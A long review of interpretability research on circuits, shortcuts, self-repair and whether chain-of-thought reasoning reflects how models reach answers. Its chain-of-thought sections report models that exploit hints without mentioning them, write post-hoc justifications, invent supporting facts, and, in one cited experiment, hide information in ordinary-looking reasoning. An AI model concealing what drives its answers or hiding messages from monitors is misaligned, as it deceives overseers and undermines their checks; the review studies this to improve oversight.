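*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) proposes scoring models on how they reach an answer, and tests the idea on two copies of a 33-million-parameter model trained to turn requests into database queries. A request might ask for a "url" when the database calls that column "website". One copy was trained with the table definition, which lists the real column names. The other was trained without it and had to learn which column names usually go with which words.

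| Definition in training | Definition in test | Whole query right | Table and column names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| No | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| Yes | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| No | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |

The mechanism-based score uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the table definition. The model passes on a pair if it meets three conditions:

- Changing the word shifts the model's preference between the right name and an alternative by more than 0.4 logits.
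- Patching the original activation at that word back into a single layer restores at least 90% of the shift.
- The layer that most often works across all the pairs also works for this one.

The copy trained with definitions passed on 76% of pairs and the other on 59%. Habibi and colleagues argue that this 17-point gap reveals a difference that accuracy hides, because the scores for table and column names differ by less than 6 points. But the share of entirely correct queries already differs by 22 points. Hiding the definition is more informative still. It reduces the first copy to zero, while the second gets 72% right without ever having seen one. (Some of the first copy's drop may come from the unfamiliar prompt.)

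The second and third conditions also add less than they seem to. The two prompts differ by only one word, so restoring that word's activation in an early layer is nearly the same as restoring the original prompt. Layers 0 to 2 accounted for 89% of the first copy's passes. The score therefore depends mostly on whether the model responds to the word at all, which an examiner can measure from the model's outputs alone.

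The 59% figure may be the most useful, because it shows that a model trained without any table definitions still passed on most pairs. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to use table definitions. The researchers needed a copy trained this way to find out how often their test gives such false passes. They say the thresholds need to be calibrated on models whose mechanisms are known.

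### Two rules that always agree

An experimenter who fully controls the training data may still not know what a model has learned. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers with 26 million parameters on documents that contradict themselves. A document might state one value for an item several times, later state a new value once, and end with a question about the current value. A model can pick the most recent value or the rarest, and both rules give the right answer on every training document.

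To separate the rules, the researchers edited test documents so that the new value appeared many times and the old one only once. The new value was still the latest, so the right answer stayed the same, but the old value was now the rarest. They recorded the share of documents in which the edit shifted the model towards the old value. A share near 1 means the model favours rare values, and a share near 0 means it favours repeated ones. A model that used only recency should show no consistent shift.

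They used 25 versions of the data and trained three models on each, with different random starting points. All 75 models got at least 99.9% of ordinary test documents right, but in 13 of the 25 versions the shares for the three models differed by more than 0.3. In the most extreme case they were 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98. Someone who had trained only the first of these three models would have confidently drawn the opposite conclusion about what models learn from such data to someone who had trained only the last.

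The results also depended on when the models were tested. Early in training, many models copied the value at a fixed distance from the end of the document. With three equally likely distances for the right value, this shortcut would be right a third of the time, and models stayed close to that accuracy for thousands of steps. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before the model learned to look up the item suggested a strong preference for repeated values, although the model could not yet find the right item. In one later run, the share rose from 0.34 to 0.86 between steps 10,000 and 12,000, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

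By contrast, models consistently learned to look up the item sooner when the old value was repeated more often. Depending on the random start, this took an average of 4,220 to 6,100 steps with three repeats and 740 to 1,180 with eight. Liao and Liang conclude that their data determined when a mechanism appeared, but not which one.

### From small models to large ones

Small models are most useful for testing detection methods. A method that can't find a planted shortcut in GPT-2 deserves little trust on a larger model, where nobody knows which shortcuts exist. Finding the planted shortcut is weaker evidence that the method will work on a larger model, because planted shortcuts are unusually simple. In most of the film-review experiments, a name always appeared with the same label. When names appeared in 0.1% of reviews and matched their usual label only 80% of the time, a misleading name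 lowered accuracy by only 4 points. A large model may combine many such weak cues, and a method that looks for a few influential heads could miss them.

Findings about what models can't do are harder to extend. Karmim and colleagues argue that a larger model would fail in the same way, since size can't make up for a missing training signal. They found the same failure in models from 124 to 774 million parameters, but only without the combined text. A large model is also trained on far more varied sentences about real people and places than these models were, which could supply the missing signal. Greenblatt's two-hop tests show at least that current models can often combine natural facts. Balesni and colleagues similarly observe that their results on fully invented facts alone would have suggested that GPT-4o couldn't combine facts at all.

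When Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model that had already learned from ordinary text, on shuffled equations, it solved 40 to 69% of the hardest five-step problems, depending on the order of the equations, compared with 2 or 3% for the small model. Stringing numbers together can't produce such scores, so the larger model had learned a better method, though still an unreliable one. GPT-4o, without special training, solved nearly 100% of three-step problems, but only about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such equations. This resembles the small model's pattern of errors, but the researchers couldn't examine GPT-4o's internals, and subtracting a variable might be harder for other reasons.

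The argument about rules that always agree applies to models of any size. Ordinary text will contain some documents where the most recent value isn't the rarest, but other pairs of rules may agree almost everywhere. Researchers can still intervene on a large model to find out which rule it uses. To learn whether the training data led to that rule, they would have to retrain the model from other random starting points, which they can rarely afford at that scale.

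## Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning can take far more steps in sequence than a single forward pass allows, but it may not need those steps to reach its answer. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, give the example of a person asked to show their work for 4 + 7. The person may remember that the answer is 11 and only then write down steps that justify it, so the steps didn't produce the answer.

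Researchers use four main tests to find out whether a model's chain of thought works the same way:

- They cut the text short and make the model answer immediately. If it already gives its final answer, it didn't need the rest of the text.
- They alter a step and check whether the next steps and the answer change to match.
- They plant a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it.
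- They train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to predict the answer the model will eventually give.

Unlike the other three tests, the hint test shows whether the written reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer, which can happen even if the model needed that reasoning.

### Answers that come before the text

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. The easy questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and the hard ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

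The researchers compared three ways of predicting the model's final choice at each point in the reasoning. The first was a probe. The second was to stop the model and make it answer with a single letter. The third was a monitor, a separate language model that read the text so far and named the option it favoured, if any.

On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could name an option. In 215 of 522 R1 answers, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the end. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe was over 90% confident in option B as soon as the question ended, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On the hard questions, the probe and the forced answers were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

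Boppana and colleagues also measured the difference in how each method's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed as the text went on. A value near 0 means the two accuracies rose together.

| Model | Probe, easy | Probe, hard | Forced answer, easy | Forced answer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 | 0.334 | 0.185 |

These figures partly reflect the difference in starting accuracy. A probe that is already accurate has little room to improve, and the monitor can't identify an option until the text favours one. The contrast between easy and hard questions is also much weaker for GPT-OSS than for R1.

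A probe might also work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. The researchers checked for this by training a probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This check is weak because no probe could learn to answer new questions from random labels. The forced answers are better evidence because they show the same pattern without a trained probe.

In other cases, the probe's prediction changed during the reasoning. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured an option that fits the older Python 2. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. R1 reconsidered or corrected itself about twice as often per step in answers where the probe was not confident throughout. But the researchers found no consistent pattern in whether these passages came before or after shifts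 in the probe's prediction, so the results don't show that the text caused the shifts.

Even on hard questions, some of the text came after the answer had largely settled. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe reached 80% confidence and used the probe's answer, they kept 97% of R1's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond with half the tokens. On the easy questions, they kept the same share of accuracy with 68% fewer tokens by using a 95% threshold.

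An answer that the probe detects before the model writes any reasoning may or may not be shallow. The model could have retrieved it through one attention head or combined several facts while processing the question. The probe shows only that the model could reach the answer without the written steps.

Changing an early answer tests more directly whether it matters. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes probes on Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, that could often read the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards a different answer changed both the reasoning and the final answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the new answer. As with the swap from Texas to California, a strong enough push could give the early answer more influence than it has in a normal run. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively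 Compute Answers During CoT*, find that in multi-step arithmetic, models instead compute the answer as they write.

### Reasoning that continues after the cut

Cutting the written reasoning short works as a test only if the model then stops reasoning. Reasoning models normally write a marker to close their thinking section, then give the answer. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted this marker early and found that some models kept reasoning in the answer section, then wrote the marker again.

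How often this happened depended on the model. Averaged over five benchmarks, it happened in 23% or 34% of answers from QwQ-32B, an open Chinese model, depending on how the researchers chose the stopping point, but in less than 3% of answers from Qwen3-14B. In a closer look at a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning, it never happened when the model closed its reasoning section itself, but it happened in about 40% of cases when the cut removed more than 90% of the reasoning.

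The extra text looked like the missing reasoning. It often contained "Wait", which these models tend to write when they reconsider a step, and it was longer when the cut had removed more. When Koh and colleagues increased the model's attention to the inserted marker, the extra reasoning became much rarer. On the mathematics problems where it had occurred, accuracy fell from 92% to 80%, so some of these answers probably depended on it. (Accuracy on the other problems rose slightly.)

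If a model gives the same answer after a cut, a researcher may therefore wrongly conclude that it didn't need the missing reasoning. This problem doesn't affect the forced answers in *Reasoning Theater*, because the models could write only one token. But stopping a model so abruptly can make it do worse. In smaller models trained on R1's reasoning, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers were often less accurate than the probe, possibly because the models weren't used to answering in the middle of a thought.

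Even a valid cut-off test doesn't show that the written reasoning misrepresents how the model reached its answer, although researchers often assume that reasoning is a rationalisation if the model gives the same answer without it. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unchanged answers and unfaithful reasoning often occurred separately. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they strongly favoured one option from the start, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when their initial preference was weak.

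### Altering a step

Kang and colleagues tested single steps in the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B as it added three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the written steps are to add 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. If the researchers change "511 + 30" to "611 + 30", a model that relies on this step should write 641 next. Over 256 sums and five kinds of step, the model followed such changes only 39% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the altered final sum, it gave the original number about half the time.

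The researchers then let the model continue writing after the change. In a sample of 60 continuations, it openly corrected the error in 73% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%. In the rest, it still reached the right answer, either by adding a step that made the error look intentional or by ignoring its written reasoning.

The alteration itself may have changed how the model worked, so these results don't necessarily show that the written steps mattered little. For the second addition, the one that gives 541, the model followed the altered number 21% of the time. Kang and colleagues then recorded the model's attention patterns on unaltered problems and forced the same patterns on the altered ones. This raised the figure to 73%. When they used attention patterns from other altered problems instead, the figure was 15%, so forcing an attention pattern doesn't by itself explain the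 increase.

The model therefore seems to use this step in a normal run but to attend elsewhere when the number looks wrong. This resembles self-repair after an ablation, except that a single wrong digit is enough to trigger it. If altering a step doesn't change the answer, that is poor evidence that the original step had no effect. Kang and colleagues found the effect most clearly at this one step, in one kind of problem, and it may be weaker elsewhere.

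### Hints that models don't mention

In 2025, Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for DeepSeek R1. Some hints attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, some put it in fake metadata, and others gave it after telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

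Anthropic then trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems, to see whether greater reliance on written reasoning would lead it to mention hints more often. The rate rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU questions and 20% on GPQA. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

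In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models, including several newer ones. The share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. R1 scored about 75%, nearly twice what Anthropic had reported for it. Different ways of counting acknowledgements may explain some of this difference. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 13 percentage points apart. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than comparing them across studies.

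A keyword search in the same study found mentions of the hint in about 88% of the thinking sections but only 29% of the final answers. Developers of many newer closed models show only a summary of the thinking section, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the model never mentioned a hint or the summary omitted it.

Models may also be more likely to mention harmful hints than helpful ones. Young describes a test by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 95% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Omitting a helpful hint is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning, since the model may also have reached the same answer through sound reasoning.

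*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's internal computation. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

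Anthropic acknowledges that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that on a difficult task a model might be less able to omit what its answer was based on.

### Arguments that don't support the answer

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models thousands of pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always correctly answered "no" to the first question, but it also wrongly answered "no" to the second 63% of the time. It compared the hemispheres in one answer to the first question, but in one answer to the second it argued that "south of" had no real meaning for places on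 different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much less accurate on one version and the error matched a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on similar questions. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but in only 2 of 4,834 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking section. Some of these contradictions could arise because the model recalled different facts for the two versions. In a typical model, though, the argument changed in 18% of the unfaithful pairs while the facts stayed the same.

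Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for illogical shortcuts in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. They kept 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess. A language model then checked each important step, and the researchers reviewed the steps it flagged.

| Model | Correct answers | Share with an illogical shortcut |
|---|---|---|
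| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking section | 69 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking section | 114 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 1.2% |

One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has positive whole-number solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without a thinking section, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the argument doesn't prove it.

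The model may have guessed, recalled the answer or done some work that it didn't write down. Recall of published solutions can't explain every case, because the researchers also found such shortcuts on the 2024 contest, held after the models' training data ended. Ignorance is also an unlikely explanation for the stronger models, since they called the same steps illogical when asked about them separately.

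The models with thinking sections had lower rates, but the counts are small, with only three answers behind one DeepSeek rate and two behind the other. The researchers also regard all the rates as lower bounds. They conclude that written reasoning is more useful for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. A visible gap in the reasoning is a reason to doubt an answer, but even a convincing argument may leave out how the model reached its answer.

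### Incomplete but necessary

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless researchers have checked it by other means. They set four conditions. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is debatable, because a model that reasoned badly and described exactly what it did would fail it, and they say soundness isn't a strict requirement.

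Barez and colleagues estimate that 22% of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought rely on it as an account of what a model computes. The evidence from hints and hard mathematics shows that this is unsafe without further checks, but not that the text is useless. Barez and colleagues describe reasoning that leaves out a hidden shortcut as "lossy, not false". Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 is a different case, because the model gave it after the answer and so couldn't have used it to reach that answer.

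Written reasoning can leave out important causes of an answer and still be necessary for reaching it, if the problem needs more steps than the model can do in one pass. The *Reasoning Theater* results are consistent with this for R1, whose answers to hard questions became predictable only gradually. Kang and colleagues cite Scott Emmons and others, who found that written reasoning is likely to matter more on harder tasks. Young reports that Bowen Baker and colleagues argue that an incomplete chain of thought can still help people notice unsafe behaviour.

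However, a model can need its written reasoning without using it as a reader would expect. Young mentions an experiment by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt in which models hid information in reasoning that looked ordinary to people. Kang and colleagues suspect that a model may also work out some of the easy steps in a hard problem before writing them down, even when it needs the text as a whole.

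Tests that alter or remove text usually measure how much models depend on it on average, but they don't establish whether a particular chain of thought is faithful. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to judge individual cases. They trace the circuits behind a few important tokens in each sentence and use them to build a diagram of how the sentences depend on one another. They compare this diagram with a second one, based on the model's representations of the sentences, and treat a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

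The method did better than earlier detectors on four datasets. But the labels in these datasets come from visible signs of unfaithfulness, so the results can't show how well it detects a shortcut hidden behind convincing text. Models trained with a known shortcut would be a better test.

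## Where ablation and circuit explanations fail

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model and checking that the score stays high. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out important parts of the model, or even describe a method that the model doesn't use. Ablating a single component can also mislead, because the rest of the model may behave differently without it.

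### Self-repair

The invented model from the earlier section on ablation has a logit difference of 4.0. Component A contributes 3.5 of this, partly through B, and the input contributes the other 0.5. Suppose the model also has a backup component that normally contributes nothing but adds 1.0 when A is missing.

| Removed | Score | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0 | – |
| A | 1.5 | 2.5 |
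| Backup | 4.0 | 0 |
| A and backup | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Ablating A now lowers the score by only 2.5, although A contributed 3.5. Ablating the backup alone has no effect, so it looks irrelevant.

Self-repair can make a stepwise answer look like a shortcut. Suppose one component carries the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin takes over when that component is ablated. If the link is strong enough, the model still answers "Austin". A researcher might then conclude that the model never needed the Texas step, when it normally takes that step and used the link only because of the ablation.

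Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small in 2022. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters. Using factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they compared each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the top answer with the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer. For most prompts and layers, the drop was smaller than the direct contribution. It should usually be larger, because ablation also removes what the layer contributes through later layers.

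When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some later MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. The researchers called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. The later layers compensated only partly for the ablation, but even this was surprising because training had never required the model to cope with missing parts.

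### Looking for backups

In GPT-2 small, self-repair hides nearly all the importance of the three name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore ablate each component both before and after removing the main ones, and rank the components by how much the effect of ablation grows. In the invented model, the backup's effect grows from 0 to 1.0 when A is removed, while an irrelevant component's effect stays at 0.

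This method worked well on GPT-2 small. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the ranking depended on the loss of the name movers in particular. They then removed the name movers while freezing the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't compensate. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, which is good evidence that these heads carry out the repair.

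The results were weaker in twelve tests with several groups of heads, where the ranking correlated only slightly with how much repair each head did (0.12 on average). The method also requires the researcher to know the main components beforehand, but on a new task those are usually what the researcher is trying to find.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) try to do without that knowledge. In GPT-2 small, patching the backups as a group had a larger effect than patching the name movers (0.74 against 0.14), which reverses their order of importance. The researchers corrected this by pinning, or holding some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. Averaged over many random choices of components to pin, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

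The same paper introduces JuntaLearner, a search method that patches many heads at once and learns which sets matter, starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones. The paper tests it on five tasks with GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Starting with large sets gave better circuits on all three models than patching only single heads during training. Pinning every eligible component made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse in other ways.

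With one setting for each model, JuntaLearner did about as well as the much simpler method of patching every head separately. The two methods averaged 0.65 and 0.64, respectively, on a scale where 1 means that removing the circuit does as much damage as patching all the heads. JuntaLearner's clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes instead of 97 on the slowest task.

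### Repair or a counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that apparent repair after an ablation may come from a "counterweight", a later component that always opposes an earlier component's signal in proportion to the signal's strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, so the score falls less than expected, even though nothing new has switched on.

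The table compares the backup from the first example with a counterweight of −1.0. In the counterweight model, the input contributes 1.5 instead of 0.5, so that both models start at 4.0.

| | A intact | A at half strength | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup's contribution | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Score with backup | 4.0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Counterweight's contribution | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Score with counterweight | 4.0 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

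Removing A gives the same result in both models, but halving its strength gives different results. A's contribution also differs between the two models. In the model with the counterweight, A adds 3.5 but also causes 1.0 of opposition, so the measured 2.5 is its correct net effect.

To test the idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values in steps, from normal to those they took on the opposite statement, and measured how later neurons and other small units responded.

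Sixty-eight of the 81 later units responded reliably, and 52 of those acted as counterweights. The researchers fitted a straight line to each unit's contribution at three strengths of the signal, then used the line to predict the contribution at two strengths in between. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but other smooth curves might fit as well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the method could be applied to followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

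This fits some of Gong and colleagues' results. The backups they studied already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers. Under Ahmad and colleagues' definition, a component can count as a counterweight even if it supports the right answer, as long as its support shrinks when the main signal grows. So the two accounts partly describe the same heads in different words. But most of the evidence for straight-line responses comes from one true-or-false task, and some backups elsewhere may really be dormant.

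Ahmad and colleagues also point out that ordinary ablations change the signal by an amount the researcher hasn't chosen. Setting a neuron to zero may weaken the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another. Varying the signal in known steps avoids this but requires a matching prompt for every test and a known component to vary.

### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object sentences, and it chose the wrong name in 884 of them. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model more than 99% of the time without explaining any of its mistakes. An average score would hardly show this failure, so the researchers measured agreement separately for the sentences the model got right and the ones it got wrong.

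They tested the published circuit and three found by automated methods. ACDC removes connections whose loss barely changes the model's output, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. The third method was EAP-IG, which estimates effects from gradients. All three aimed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes. These are the results with mean ablation:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Right answers matched | Wrong answers matched |
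|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuits had only two names to choose from, so whenever one failed to reproduce one of the model's mistakes, it gave the right answer. By these figures, the published circuit would get about 0.6% of all the sentences wrong, making it slightly more accurate than the full model it is supposed to explain, which gets 0.9% wrong.

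The result was different with resample ablation, where the published circuit matched 40.6% of the mistakes but only 91.2% of the right answers. Circuits don't always miss most of a model's mistakes. On another task, completing the documentation of a Python function, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of a small model's mistakes, though only 65.6% of its right answers.

A circuit with 1% of Gemma 2 2B's connections matched 80.3% of the model's right answers on new questions but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. The rarity of mistakes probably doesn't explain this gap, because the model got 38% of the science questions wrong in the set used to find the circuit.

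Wrong answers also tend to have small margins, so a small change can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this explained the gap in agreement by comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins. For a Llama 3.1 8B circuit on science questions, agreement on right answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7% when they kept only answers with small margins, below the 54.9% for wrong answers. Small margins could explain the whole gap there, but the gaps on indirect object identification remained for every circuit.

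The researchers tried several remedies. Giving mistakes half the total weight during the ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%. Using a set of examples that was half mistakes had a similar effect. Choosing different replacement values for the ablated parts also seemed to help, but adding a constant to the score of the wrong name reproduced at least as many mistakes.

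Restoring parts of the model worked much better. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads to add back to the published circuit at particular positions in the sentence, and chose 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, the circuit's agreement with the full model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on the model's mistakes and fell only from 99.3% to 98.9% on its right answers. Random additions of the same kind typically reproduced 29% of mistakes, and adding a constant in favour of the wrong name reproduced 20%, so the improvement came from these particular heads.

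The additions reproduced 137 more mistakes, and the researchers traced many of them to the object that one person gave the other. When they replaced what the added heads read from a word such as "bone" with what the heads would have read from "snack", the circuit chose the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. The information about the object changed the signals that normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In fewer cases, early heads had changed how the model represented the right name, so later heads copied it less or suppressed it more.

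A shortcut often gives the right answer and can be seen only in the model's mistakes. The published circuit chooses the name that isn't repeated, which is a sound rule for these sentences. Someone who relied on that circuit would miss that the object being given can also influence GPT-2's choice, even though it is irrelevant to who receives it. A circuit for a capability evaluation could omit an irrelevant cue in the same way.

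Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting how often a circuit matches the full model on the model's mistakes as well as on its right answers. The check is easy to run, but it requires enough mistakes to measure agreement, and a circuit could reproduce a mistake through a different mechanism than the model's. The repair of the published circuit is also only one success, and it left about a quarter of the mistakes unexplained.

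### Circuits that serve every task

Removing the circuit for one task should hurt performance on that task more than on others. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (May 2026) tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and science questions.

They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each of 1,000 examples, made up of the most important 10% of components. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks, and once with individual neurons. The table shows how much of each example's circuit also belonged to the task's circuit, and how much more accuracy fell when they removed a task's own circuit than when they removed another task's.

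| Parts of the circuit | Median reuse between examples | Extra damage to its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent but almost entirely unspecific to the task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Removing an entire MLP block is likely to damage almost anything a model does, so if ablating one ruins answers to two-hop questions, that alone is not evidence that the block combines facts.

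Neuron circuits were specific, but most of the important neurons changed from one example to the next. This could be because the model uses different heuristics for different examples, as Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic, or because of errors in the estimates for individual neurons. Either way, a list of the neurons that most examples share leaves out most of what the model uses on any single example.

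The circuits found also depended heavily on the method. Li and Subramani repeated the work with relevance propagation and measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, equivalent to sharing 18 components if each circuit has 25. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, equivalent to sharing about 9 components out of 25.

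EAP-IG also chose more components from early layers than relevance propagation did, so a researcher who estimates the depth of a computation from one of these circuits may be measuring a bias of the method. The main contrast appeared with both methods, as specificity under relevance propagation was also low for heads and blocks (5.4 points) and much higher for neurons (26.8 points).

In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of features were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani also suggest that the lack of specificity may be real, because a model could sensibly reuse the same components for many tasks. If so, the circuits would be less wrong, but no more useful for explaining a particular answer.

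Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose scoring a circuit by the damage its removal does to its own task, minus the damage it does to other tasks. On Qwen3, one version of EAP-IG was among the best methods at disrupting four of the five tasks, but its corrected score was negative on three tasks. The correction is therefore useful for finding unspecific circuits. The new search method, JuntaLearner, averaged a corrected score of 0.48 over all three models, which was again little better than the 0.47 for ordinary patching of each head separately. That version of EAP-IG averaged 0.29.

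### Testing the paths as well as the parts

The published indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues ablated everything else. One of the researchers who found it later tested it with causal scrubbing, which checks the connections as well as the components. In that test, the circuit kept only 50% of the logit difference when all paths through MLP blocks stayed intact, and 22% under a stricter version that left intact only the direct connections between its heads and a few specified routes from the input.

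The gap has two likely causes. Causal scrubbing resamples activations, which does more harm than replacing them with averages. It also cuts connections between the circuit's heads that the explanation doesn't mention, while mean ablation leaves all connections between those heads intact. The 22% figure is imprecise because the test used only 100 sentences and the results varied widely between them. The researcher still thought that the circuit was probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the model's success, but that many other paths also mattered and would be hard to describe briefly.

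The longest chain in the published circuit goes through four heads, but if most of the logit difference depends on connections outside the explanation, we can't infer from its length how long the model's most important paths are.

### Simple circuits by design

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to avoid unmanageable numbers of paths by training small transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. These circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

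One circuit determined whether a model closed a list with one bracket or two. It estimated how deeply the lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far and comparing the average with a threshold. The researchers predicted from this heuristic that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

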